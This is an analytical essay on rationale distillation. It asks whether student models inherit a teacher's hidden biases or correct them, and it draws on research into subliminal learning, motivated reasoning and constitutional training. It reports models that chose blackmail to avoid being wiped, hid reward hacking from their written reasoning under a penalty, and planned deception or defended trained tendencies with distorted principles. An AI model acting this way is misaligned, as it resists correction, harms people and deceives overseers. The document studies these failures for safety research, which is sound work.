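How much misalignment a student inherits may depend heavily on the subject of the reasoning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that students became more misaligned when they learned from a misaligned teacher, but did not reach the teacher's rate. Mathematics problems transferred much less misalignment than broad natural-language data did. Moral rationales are probably closer to the broad data, though the experiment did not test them separately.

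A bias about surgeons is also more specific than general misalignment. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes the misalignment that students acquire through subliminal learning as modest and diffuse, with no specific targeted disposition. That would make subliminal learning a poor way to pass on a rule about rank.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It trained a teacher on 50,000 examples of an arbitrary numerical rule, had it write unrelated text, and filtered out anything connected with the rule. The rule explained 92% of the variation in the teacher's outputs and 38% in those of a student trained on the filtered text. So a specific rule can pass through unrelated text, though only in part. A rule about rank is simpler, and the nurse's records show it directly.

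### Teachers and students with different origins

Cloud and colleagues had a mathematical reason to think that transfer requires the teacher and student to share a base model, the model both were trained from. Under suitable conditions, if the two start with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction aligned with the change in the teacher's weights, whatever the outputs are about. The researchers found no transfer between models that started from different random weights.

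Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition with small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' filtered number sequences, and trained control students on numbers from unbiased models. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and how large the increase was among those students.

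| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can thus occur without a shared base model, but it is then much weaker and less reliable. These models all had about a billion parameters or fewer, and a preference for an animal is a simple trait. Still, the results suggest that this risk is greatest in self-training and in constitutional pipelines where a model learns from its own revisions.

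Another experiment by Tang and colleagues shows how little of the pattern may be visible in any single record. They counted how often the biased teacher used each number at the start of its sequences, then took sequences from an unbiased model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. No number depended on the prompt or on the numbers around it, so the frequencies were the only information from the teacher in the new sequences.

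Pythia students trained on these artificial sequences still showed 40–92% of the original transfer, and OLMo students showed 5–36%. Earlier studies made similar changes in models trained to follow instructions and found that most of the transfer disappeared. Where the frequencies do carry the preference, a reviewer could read every sequence and find no sign of it, just as a reviewer of the nurse's records would miss the difference between 90% and 60%.

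The size of a teacher's bias doesn't fully predict how much of it a student will acquire. In a different setup, where the teacher graded the student's own text token by token, Tang and colleagues gave the teacher its preference through synthetic documents. When they moved the statements of preference from the end of each document to the start, the teacher was about equally biased, but the student acquired much less of the preference. A developer who has measured *D* in a teacher therefore has to measure it again in the student.

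### When deleting the suspect records fails

One response to a hidden bias is to delete the records most likely to contain it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes informal experiments on why this often works badly. The researchers took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and fine-tuned it on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses to 10,000 prompts. They measured three traits of Gemini models: expressing negative emotion when repeatedly told they are wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

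The student acquired the doubts about the year and the tendency to blackmail from these responses, but not from other models' responses to the same prompts. Its level of negative emotion did not depend significantly on which model had written the responses, so the researchers pursued only the other two traits. They identified the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to these prompts with another source's largely removed the doubts about the year, but dropping the prompts altogether had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and the 540 prompts where a response involved role play.

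The researchers do not think subliminal learning explains this, because the teacher and student started from different weights. They suggest that milder versions of a trait elsewhere in the data may be enough to pass it on, or that the student learns from the responses as a whole what sort of assistant would write them. Students generally scored higher on these two traits when their teachers did, but they showed less doubt about the year and more blackmail than the teacher.

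If a developer deleted every case about a surgeon from the nurse's records, the student might still learn a general deference to authority from the remaining cases and apply it to surgeons. Keeping the surgeon cases but replacing their verdicts with ones from a teacher that ignores rank would give the student a different pattern to learn. This is an inference from two unrelated traits, but a developer could easily test it by training one student each way and checking whether their verdicts change when the rank is swapped.

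### What the student writes about its verdict

The student's bias would be easy to find if its rationales mentioned it. Howe and Carroll studied what a model writes when a tendency from its training conflicts with principles in its prompt. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, in five settings:

- complying with harmful requests
- preferring a risky option
- preferring a safe option
- preferring an immediate reward
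- preferring a larger, delayed reward

In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training example. The researchers used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to make the wanted behaviour more likely. The scores depended on what the model did and whether it used the right format, and did not directly reward or penalise the reasons it gave.

Howe and Carroll then added to the prompt a written constitution that called for the opposite of the trained behaviour. For example, a model trained to prefer immediate rewards received principles that favoured long-term benefit. As training went on, the models followed these principles less often and increasingly distorted them to fit the trained behaviour. One model justified choosing an immediate reward by misreading a principle about helpfulness and adding that the user might not need the larger reward in a year. Another concluded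 that writing a racist essay would help society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism.

A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored each piece of reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the average rose in all five settings. When one of the researchers rated 50 examples by hand, 27 scores matched the model's exactly and 46 were within one point. When given the reasoning, small monitoring models also sometimes approved answers they had rejected when given the answer alone.

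This supports the premise about the student's rationales, because the models defended a trained tendency with reasons taken from the principles that the tendency violated. The design may exaggerate the effect. Outside the harmful-request setting, the prompt asked the model what it thought was correct before it worked through the principles, which encourages it to defend its first choice. When the researchers told the model to follow the principles instead, it complied more often, but motivated reasoning still usually grew, though less smoothly. The researchers ran each experiment once. The tendency came from rewards, not a teacher's rationales, so the experiments don't show that rationales can pass on such a tendency.

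Chua and colleagues (2025) came closer to rationale distillation because they used supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models on harmful responses and found that this could lead the models to play down dangerous actions in their reasoning, as Howe and Carroll explain. The models could thus give reassuring reasons for a harmful tendency they had learned from examples. However, the models sometimes openly planned in their reasoning to deceive the user, so a harmful tendency does not always come with a respectable explanation.

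### Penalties on the words

Developers may also make a student less open by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The run did not contribute to any released model.

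*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During the run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less often.

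A filter that removes rationales with unacceptable reasons could have a similar effect on a training set. Suppose the teacher in the nurse example now sometimes gives its real reason. It spares 400 senior colleagues, 100 of whom it would have spared at any rank and 300 of whom it spares because they are senior. In 100 of those 300 cases, the rationale includes seniority as a reason. The developer finds these 100 rationales alarming and deletes them.

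| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Senior cases in the training set | 1,000 | 900 |
| Senior cases ending in "report it" | 600 (60%) | 600 (67%) |
| Gap from junior cases (90%) | 30 points | 23 points |
| Verdicts caused by rank | 300 | 200 |
| Share of these that mention rank | 33% | 0% |

The filter removes every mention of the gap's cause but closes less than a quarter of the gap. The developer would do better to count the filtered rationales by verdict before discarding them, because they are the best available clue to what else is in the data.

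### A student that stated its bad reasons

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (*Follow the Norm*, 2026) provide the clearest evidence that a student can be open about unattractive reasons. They took rules about fairness and cheating from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday social norms, and had GPT-5 mini write rules that contradicted them. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three models, one on the original rules and one on the contradictory ones. They then gave all the models dilemmas about whether to reveal or conceal something, such as favouritism in a company's decisions.

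Human coders classified the reasons in each rationale without knowing which version of the model had written it. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-3.2-11B mostly cited rules or moral principles. After training on the contradictory rules, 85% of its rationales cited self-interest, such as protecting someone's reputation. About 65% of Pixtral-12B's did the same, while Qwen-3.5-9B still gave moral reasons about 70% of the time. These percentages are rough because the coders read only about 20 rationales per condition. Some of the reasons they counted as self-interested concerned the reputation of a company or a colleague rather than the model's own interests.

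These results suggest that training on bad norms does not always lead models to invent respectable reasons. The training text was full of self-interested reasons, which most clearly separated the two sets of rules. The frequencies of selected keywords in the contradictory rules correlated with those in the models' later output at 0.81 to 0.90. These students apparently learned to give the kinds of reasons they had read. A student that read only about patient safety would probably cite patient safety, so the study does not refute the laundering argument, but it shows that the argument depends on what the training text contains.

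Two details make the openness less reassuring. The models trained on contradictory rules also used the phrase "set clear boundary" to justify concealing information, so they did describe some of the new behaviour in respectable language. When the prompt told the same LLaMA model to be honest and fair, all of its sampled rationales cited moral principles. Nguyen and colleagues see this as evidence that a prompt can suppress the effect of training. It also means that an auditor who used only that prompt would find no trace of the self-interested training in the rationales.

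Each premise of the laundering argument therefore has some support, but the support comes from separate experiments with different models and tasks. None of these studies followed a hidden cause from a teacher's moral verdicts, through a filter, into a student's verdicts and rationales.

### Deleted instructions: laundering or teaching?

Many pipelines delete unobjectionable instructions. Suppose a developer tells a teacher model, "Put patients' safety before loyalty to colleagues, whatever their rank." The teacher advises reporting the surgeon, because the next shift will rely on the record. The developer then deletes the instruction and trains a student model on the rest. Constitutional AI deletes its principles in this way, and Kutasov and colleagues delete instructions about how to respond.

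The definition of laundering, read literally, covers this case. Without the instruction, the teacher might have advised a private conversation, so the instruction was a cause of the verdict. The record omits it and gives only acceptable reasons. An auditor of the student would not learn that a company chose this priority, or that another company might have chosen differently. The student can't disclose the instruction, because it was not in the training data. The training method isn't reassuring, because experiments on subliminal learning also delete an instruction and still find its effect in the student.

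The case for describing such training as teaching starts from how people learn. A senior nurse may tell a trainee to always think of the next shift. Years later, the trainee does so without a reminder and gives the next shift as her reason for reporting a false record. Her explanation is faithful even though she doesn't mention the senior nurse, because the senior nurse influenced her by giving her that reason. Every reason a person or model holds has a history, so if leaving out the history made a rationale unfaithful, no rationale could be faithful.

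The disagreement is about how the deleted cause affects the verdict. An instruction to protect patients can affect it through the student's stated reason, in which case the advice should change if the false entry poses no risk. Unlike the instruction, a preference for surgeons competes with the stated reason, because it changes the advice according to rank even when the risk stays the same.

A developer can apply this distinction by checking whether the deleted text contains the reasons the student is taught to give. In the invented examples below, the student always learns to cite the patient's safety.

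| Deleted text | Same reasons? | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Put patients' safety before loyalty to colleagues. | Yes | Ordinary teaching |
| Protect surgeons, because they bring in revenue. Do not mention this. | No | Laundering |
| Put patients' safety first, and avoid advice that could lead to a lawsuit against the hospital. | In part | Laundering, if the fear of a lawsuit changes any verdicts |
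| The correct verdict is "report it". Write the reasoning that leads to this verdict. | It gives no reasons | Depends on why someone chose the verdict |

Bai and colleagues' example about a neighbour's wifi meets the criterion because the deleted critique and the revised answer both cited privacy and the law. The student's record omits the source of those reasons but does not replace the reasons with more attractive ones.

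When the deleted text mixes several reasons, the developer can remove one at a time and run the teacher again. If the sentence about lawsuits makes no difference to the verdicts, deleting it hides nothing important. If the sentence changes the verdict from "report it" to "have a private word" in 10% of cases, the student is learning to protect the hospital while giving reasons about patients. The developer could then stop giving the teacher that sentence, or keep it and have the teacher state the concern about lawsuits in its rationales.

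An instruction that contains only a verdict is harder to judge. The person who wrote the answer key may have chosen "report it" because of the risk to patients, in which case the student learns the real reason, even though another model reconstructed it. Or the person may have followed a hospital policy designed to limit legal costs. The deleted text is the same in both cases, so the developer needs a record of how the answers were chosen.

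The criterion applies only to the text the developer deletes. In the example with the 30-point gap, the preference for senior colleagues was in the teacher's weights, and the deleted prompt could have been a flawless statement about patient safety. The developer would still need to swap the rank to detect the preference. A matching reason also doesn't guarantee that the student will use it.

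## Correction: when the student acts on the stated reasons

A student could improve on its teacher in two ways. It could act on a reason that did not influence the teacher, because it writes the reason before the verdict and learns to base the verdict on it. It could also lose some of the teacher's errors, because training on many records averages them out. These claims need different evidence, because a student could follow its stated reasons and still repeat the teacher's errors, or lose the errors without using its written reasoning.

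### How a reason could gain influence

A stated reason could come to influence the student's verdict through the second part of the training loss, which covers predicting the verdict from the situation and the rationale. In the invented set of 2,000 records, every rationale about the next shift ends in "report it", and every rationale about a quick correction ends in "have a private word". Because the rationale predicts the verdict perfectly, rank adds no further information. The student can therefore reduce this part of the loss almost to zero by relying on the rationale, even if the teacher chose each verdict before writing the rationale.

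If the teacher attaches the same sentence about patient safety to both verdicts, the sentence can't help the student predict which verdict comes next. Rank can, so training favours using rank. Vague reasons that would fit any verdict are therefore the least likely to come to influence the student's verdicts.

Even when the student acts on its stated reasons, the colleague's rank can affect which argument it writes. For full correction, the verdict has to depend on the argument, and the argument has to depend on the facts of the case instead of rank.

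### Cushman's useful fiction

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization is rational* (2020) that something similar happens in people. In his account, people rationalize when they act first and then make up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. They often go on to adopt those beliefs and desires. Cushman thinks this is useful, even though it looks like a mistake, because much behaviour comes from instincts, habits and social norms, which contain information that a person has never put into words.

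For example, an infant pulls back from a high edge by instinct, without any belief about heights. If it then explains its behaviour by concluding that heights are dangerous, it is wrong about why it pulled back. Cushman calls this explanation a useful fiction, because heights are dangerous and the infant can use the new belief in situations that the instinct does not cover.

Many reasons could explain the same act, so Cushman describes the choice between them as roughly Bayesian:

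P(desires, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | desires, beliefs) × P(desires, beliefs)

Someone who recoils from a snake could conclude that snakes bite or that they shoot crossbows. Either belief would explain the recoil, but the second is too implausible to begin with. In the same way, a model that has to explain the verdict "report it" will probably cite the risk to patients rather than a dislike of junior staff. It would have more trouble explaining the whole set of verdicts this way, because only rank explains why similar cases end differently. Explaining verdicts one at a time can therefore produce better reasons than the ones that led to the verdicts.

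In commentaries published with the article, Neil Levy and, separately, Philip Pärnamets and colleagues point out that a person can explain an act to someone else, who then adopts the reasons. This is closer to the case of a teacher and a student. Cushman accepts the point and gives an example. Someone told "Eat these cookies!" can only obey or refuse, but someone told "I eat these cookies because I love the peanuts in them" can decide differently if they are allergic to peanuts. Likewise, a student that learns to report false records because of the next shift could decide differently when there is no next shift.

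Two other commentators, Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel, doubt that rationalization usually works this well. They describe Dana, who receives $20 in change instead of $1. She decides that a cashier who makes such mistakes deserves to lose the money, and keeps it, although she would condemn anyone else who did the same. If someone refuted her reason, she would look for another, because self-interest sustains her conclusion. They consider this kind of rationalization typical. A teacher that spares surgeons and cites morale on the ward is more like Dana than like the infant.

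Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that people rationalize mainly to protect their reputations. They cite experiments in which people made worse choices when they had to justify them, because they picked whatever was easiest to defend. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer think rationalization is rare. In one of Cushman's main examples, people who wrongly believed they had chosen a holiday destination raised their rating of it by less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale.

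Cushman replies that experimenters usually trick people into choices with no good reason behind them, so people can learn little from those choices. He also distinguishes self-serving rationalization, like Dana's, from a "self-benefitting" kind that improves later reasoning, and agrees that how often the second kind occurs is an open question.

The argument works only if the original behaviour comes from a source that is right more often than not. Natural selection makes instincts reliable in this way, but only for survival and reproduction, and Cushman concedes that "what is fit for nature may be unfit for ethics". Nothing comparable ensures that a teacher model's moral verdicts are usually right. A student that adopts the teacher's invented reasons may benefit if the verdicts reflect decent human judgment, but if they reflect deference to surgeons, it may come to act on a bad reason.

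Cushman compares rationalization to reflective equilibrium, a method in moral philosophy that adjusts principles and judgments about particular cases until they agree. Correction in the nurse's case requires changing a judgment to fit a principle. The student has to take the principle about patients from the verdicts on junior colleagues and use it to overturn the verdict on the surgeon.

### Averaging out the teacher's errors

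The second claim rests on the arithmetic of voting. Suppose five judgments of a yes-or-no question are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The gain depends on the errors being independent. In the second row of this table, all the judgments are wrong together on 20% of cases. On the rest, each is right 87.5% of the time, so each is still right 70% of the time overall.

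| Errors | One judgment | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| Shared on 20% of cases | 70% | 79% | 80% |

The second majority cannot exceed 80%, however many judgments it includes. A teacher's random mistakes are like the errors in the first row, while its deference to surgeons is an error shared across records.

Training alone doesn't make the student choose the majority verdict. A student that imitates perfectly learns the proportions in its data. If 70% of the verdicts on one kind of case are right, it gives the right verdict with probability 0.7, so sampling its answers reproduces the teacher's accuracy. The improvement comes from always taking the student's most probable verdict.

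Always choosing the most probable verdict can remove a bias or enlarge it. In the invented records, the teacher reports 90% of junior colleagues and 60% of senior ones. A student given only the colleague's rank would report everyone if it always chose the most probable verdict, and the gap would vanish. But if the teacher had reported only 40% of senior colleagues, the same student would report every junior colleague and no senior ones, widening the gap from 50 points to 100.

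Averaging also helps short verdicts more than it helps rationales. Thousands of records may end in the same two or three verdicts, so errors can cancel out, but a particular claim about a drug or a hospital may occur only once, with no other records to correct it. This is one possible reason why the medical student model in Jiang and colleagues' study gave more correct answers and more false reasoning steps. When a student surpasses its teacher after people have filtered the records, their judgments have added information that averaging can't supply.

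### Training a student to follow its reasons

Researchers noticed early that a student might write a rationale and then ignore it. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 100 rationales written by GPT-3 and found that 42% added no information to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. They expected students to learn from such examples that the rationale and the answer are mostly unrelated. Their method changes how the teacher writes rationales and how the student learns.

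The teacher sees the correct answer and writes by contrastive decoding, which favours words that become more likely because of that answer. For each possible next token, the researchers compute:

*G* = log [p(token | question, correct answer, text so far) / p(token | question, wrong answer, text so far)]

Contrastive decoding adds *G*, which measures how much more likely a token is given the correct answer than given a wrong one, to the token's ordinary log-probability and chooses the token with the highest total. Another version uses an empty answer instead of a wrong one. When the question was whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, the ordinary method produced a rationale saying that the back is part of the body and not a fruit. Contrastive decoding produced one saying that the spine supports the body, so someone with back pain could not pick strawberries. In a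 human evaluation, the share of rationales that supported the answer rose from 48% to 63%.

This makes the rationale depend more on a given answer, whereas a derive-first prompt is meant to make it depend less. The rationales are openly post-hoc, and the method is meant to make them influence the student even though they did not influence the teacher.

The correction for the student is counterfactual training. In the nurse's case, the researchers would tell the teacher that "say nothing" is correct and collect its rationale, perhaps that one missed dose is harmless. They would then give the student this rationale in its context and train the student to answer "say nothing". The loss covers only the verdict, and a keyword marks the example as counterfactual. Since the same situation now leads to different verdicts depending on the rationale, the student can't rely on the situation alone.

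Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by how much a rationale helps a separate model predict the student's answer. Unlike Mayne and colleagues' test, theirs did not alter the question. Counterfactual training raised this score on four question-answering tests and left the students' accuracy about the same. The score is imperfect because a rationale that simply states the answer would also raise it.

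In a more direct test, the researchers randomly replaced half the words in the student's rationale and fed the damaged text back to it. A student trained on human-written rationales lost as little as 1.1 points of accuracy on CommonsenseQA, so its answers depended little on what it wrote. Students trained with the new method lost more accuracy, and they also gained more when given better rationales. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, probably because they could answer more questions without the rationale.

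Faithfulness may have reduced accuracy more than these tests suggested. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) later tested a LLaMA2-7B student on five broader sets of questions. It averaged 31.6% with SCOTT, 44.3% with ordinary distillation, and 52.9% with their own method, CoPeD.

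CoPeD gives the student two tasks. With only the question, it learns to write a correct rationale, the words "the rationale is right", and then the answer. With the question and a flawed rationale marked as wrong, it learns to write a corrected rationale. It therefore never practises drawing a wrong answer from a bad argument, as a SCOTT student does. The researchers treat a rationale as correct if it led the teacher to the right answer, but they know that this is unreliable, so they also weight the training examples. With *L*ᵣ and *L*ₐ for the student's losses on the rationale and the answer, an example's weight falls as this quantity rises:

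*L*ᵣ + *L*ₐ + |*L*ᵣ − *L*ₐ|

Xie and colleagues include the last term to measure how well the rationale and answer fit together. But the whole expression equals twice the larger of the two losses, so the weight depends only on whichever part the student predicts less well. On moral questions, this could favour familiar arguments over unfamiliar ones. A conventional excuse for not reporting a surgeon would count for more than a sound but unusual reason to report one.

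Xie and colleagues report that CoPeD improves faithfulness and soundness, but they define both terms differently from how they apply to the nurse's case. Their faithfulness score is the share of rationales that a judge model rates as supporting the student's own answer, and their soundness score is the share rated as supporting the correct answer. By their definition of faithfulness, the nurse's record would count as faithful even if the colleague's junior rank had determined the decision.

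### Gains without any reasoning

The strongest evidence against the first claim comes from *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* by Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), who trained three small students, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, on rationales from a model with seven billion parameters. They put the rationale before the answer in one condition and after it in another, where the student had already answered by the time it could write any reasoning. They also shuffled the words of each rationale into a random order. The table averages the three students' accuracy.

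| What the student learned to write | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66.5% | 58.4% | 69.8% |
| Rationale, then answer | 69.5% | 66.4% | 73.7% |
| Answer, then rationale | 72.0% | 70.6% | 76.9% |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 26.6% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 71.0% | 69.0% | 76.0% |
| Answer, then a few key words | 73.3% | 71.5% | 77.7% |

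Students did best when the rationale could not influence the answer, and they kept most of the gain when the rationale was no longer readable. A few key words, which the researchers picked by estimating how strongly each word affected the answer, worked at least as well as the full rationale.

So when a student's accuracy improves after training on rationales, that doesn't show that the student reasons its way to its answers. This weakens the natural interpretation of many distillation results, including the gains Li and colleagues reported on two of the same tests. The same would hold for moral verdicts. A student might give better advice about false records because words such as "dose", "shift" and "record" have strengthened its association between falsified records and "report it". It would then include a sentence about the next shift because its training examples had one.

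The collapse in the fourth row doesn't prove that students rely on coherent reasoning when it comes first. These students averaged 33% on QuaRel, where guessing between the two options would score 50%, so they were probably failing to produce a usable answer at all. When the researchers masked most of the words in rationales placed before the answer, the students often filled their output with mask symbols until they ran out of space.

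The results are still compatible with a different kind of learning from reasons. The content of the rationales mattered, because meaningless filler tokens before the answer never helped as much as real rationales, and words chosen by Word2Vec, a general measure of how similarly words are used, gave no overall gain. A rationale that mentions the next dose shows the student which of the many details in a case is important, which a bare verdict does not do. If training makes the student's verdicts more sensitive to that detail, the stated reason has influenced its conduct through the weights, without any reasoning when it answers.

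A rationale with its words shuffled can still show that a colleague's trust and a patient's risk are both relevant. It can't show which outweighs the other, although the verdict beside it may. Moral reasons often depend on exceptions and comparisons, so shuffling might damage moral rationales more than rationales for commonsense questions. Wadhwa and colleagues did not test this, but a developer could easily repeat their comparison on moral cases.

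### What newer students do with their reasoning

Newer distilled models, which learn from long reasoning by much stronger teachers, behave differently. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of model on five sets of multiple-choice questions, including CommonsenseQA. They asked each model for an answer before it reasoned and again after each reasoning step, and recorded how often the final answer differed from the first.

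| Kind of model | Final answer differs from the first |
|---|---|
| Distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 65% |
| Instruction-tuned | 25% |
| Trained to reason by reinforcement learning | 24% |

The distilled models often corrected an initial mistake, and their confidence in the final answer tended to jump near the end of the reasoning. This appears to be what the first claim predicts, since the students learned to write reasons before answers and their answers came to depend on what they wrote.

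However, the distilled models were much less certain at the start. A model that guessed among four options and then gave an unrelated final answer would change its answer 75% of the time. The distilled models changed theirs 65% of the time, which suggests that many of their first answers were little better than guesses. Distillation may have made the written reasoning more useful, or it may have made the models worse at answering without it. The instruction-tuned models often reached similar accuracy while relying on their reasoning much less. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the distilled models learned general procedures from the teacher's text and did not go through the later training on human preferences, which can push a model towards explanations people like.

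They also planted hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and examined cases where the hint changed the answer. If the hint alone had determined the answer, the model should have been confident in the hinted option from the start. In the two smaller distilled models, confidence instead often rose during the reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint, so the text was leading the model to the hinted answer. Among the models trained by reinforcement learning, some reasoning cited the hint but hardly changed the model's confidence. So a rationale can influence a verdict without being faithful, and one that mentions a cause of the verdict may have little influence itself.

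The point at which training stops may matter too. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks, such as sorting people by height, where every intermediate step has a known correct value. They found that early in training, the models often gave correct answers while skipping or contradicting the written steps. The steps and answers became consistent later in training. A developer who stops training as soon as accuracy levels off might therefore get a student whose stated reasons don't yet match its verdicts.

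In some of these tasks, the models needed to write out the steps. Models that learned to follow a chain of two facts about unfamiliar entities answered every test question correctly when they wrote the steps and none when they gave only the answer. In another task, finding the one entity that met two conditions, the models got 93% of the written steps right but only 1% of the answers, so correct steps do not guarantee that a model can draw the conclusion. All of these results come from tiny models and tasks with one correct path, so it is uncertain whether a large model that already knows how to answer moral questions would go through the same phase.

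There is also some evidence that students learn which parts of the reasoning to use. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) studied "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the rest of a chain of thought. These are often plans or second thoughts, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". The researchers identified them by how much attention they receive from later sentences. Attention is the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text.

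On mathematics problems, the correlation between the teacher's and student's rankings of the sentences rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after. The overlap between their top five sentences rose from 0.33 to 0.41, where 1 means identical lists. Most of the agreement existed before training, so the student learned only a little about which sentences to focus on. But deleting top-ranked sentences from the teacher's text consistently made it worse training material, even though the final answers stayed the same. Lee and colleagues also found, in mathematics, that deleting one line per rationale greatly changed what their student learned.

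These findings limit Wadhwa and colleagues' objection without removing it. Small students with short rationales can improve without using their reasoning, but larger students trained on long reasoning often do use it. Neither group learned from moral rationales. These tend to be short and to accompany verdicts that a model can reach immediately, which makes them closer to the material in Wadhwa and colleagues' experiment. The first claim is therefore plausible for a student that works through a hard dilemma at length, but doubtful for one that adds two sentences to an easy verdict.

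### When the reasons are bad

A student that acts on its stated reasons may not give better advice than one that ignores them. Suppose two students write the same rationales for 100 cases in which the nurse should report her colleague. Of these rationales, 80 are sound and 20 wrongly claim that the missed dose doesn't matter. One student ignores its rationales and is still right in 90 cases. The other always does what its rationale supports, so it is right in only 80.

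| Correct verdicts out of 100 | Student that ignores its rationales | Student that follows them |
|---|---|---|
| With the original rationales | 90 | 80 |
| After someone corrects the 20 false rationales | 90 | 100 |
| After someone makes 20 of the sound ones false | 90 | 60 |

The second student is more faithful and gives worse advice. Because its verdicts depend on its stated reasons, people can improve the verdicts by improving the reasons, as Wang and colleagues found when they supplied better rationales. A persuasive user or a careless teacher can also make the verdicts worse by supplying bad reasons. Counterfactual training, which rewards a student for drawing the wrong verdict from a bad argument, could increase that risk if the student also did this in its ordinary work.

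A student that acts on its stated reasons can also keep a hidden bias. If its verdict always follows its argument but rank affects which argument it writes, the gap *D* can stay as large as it was in the teacher. A developer can locate the source of the gap by pasting the same rationale into both versions of each case. If the verdicts then agree, rank affects the verdict only through the choice of argument. More training on following the argument would not help this student, which needs examples where the colleague's rank changes but the argument stays the same.

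## What constitutional training on moral reasons has achieved

A student model that acts on its stated reasons needs good ones, and some developers now try to supply them in writing. Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, *Claude's constitution*, explains the reasons for its guidance "since we want Claude to understand and ideally agree" with it. Kutasov and colleagues give the fullest public account of what training on such reasons has done. They studied a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models in 2025, and ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, one of those models.

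### Blackmail and other temptations

In the best-known test, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can accept being wiped or threaten to expose him. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs. One similar test tempts the model to sabotage research, and another tempts it to frame someone for a crime. The researchers call such tests honeypots, and the next table shows misbehaviour rates averaged over all three.

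The models that chose blackmail often gave reasons. One called blackmail "an ethical gray area" but justified it on the grounds that the model could not serve American interests after being wiped.

Kutasov and colleagues think the cause was that the earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. When the model had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned from general text, including stories about AIs that behave badly.

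Researchers first tried training on examples of the right behaviour. They had Claude write scenarios similar to the tests, sampled responses, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which a judge model found that the assistant had resisted the temptation to misbehave. Training on these transcripts lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

They then added an instruction to the prompt when sampling the responses and deleted it before training. The best version of this instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and work within established rules. The assistant again resisted in every transcript they kept, but it devoted more of its response to the ethics of the situation. Training on these responses lowered misbehaviour to about 3%. Some comparisons gave similar results when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of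 examples does not explain the difference.

In one published sample, the training text still reflects the deleted instruction. The instruction reads "You are deeply opposed to deception", and the response includes "I am explicitly opposed to deception". Without the instruction, nothing in the record explains the word "explicitly", and the student learns the sentence as a description of itself. This would count as ordinary teaching rather than laundering, because the deleted instruction and the response give the same reason.

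### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Training on near copies of a test can lower the test score without improving much else. The models trained this way did no better on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers therefore built a dataset they call "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The pipeline has six steps:

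1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are fairly high.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the draft and improve it.
5. Sample a response under an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

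In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Attacks are getting faster, but an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. The assistant declines to name a threshold because the decision belongs to people who know the grid. It suggests finding out why that response went wrong, and letting automated defences act without approval only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

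| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, filtered for the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with responses that discuss the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
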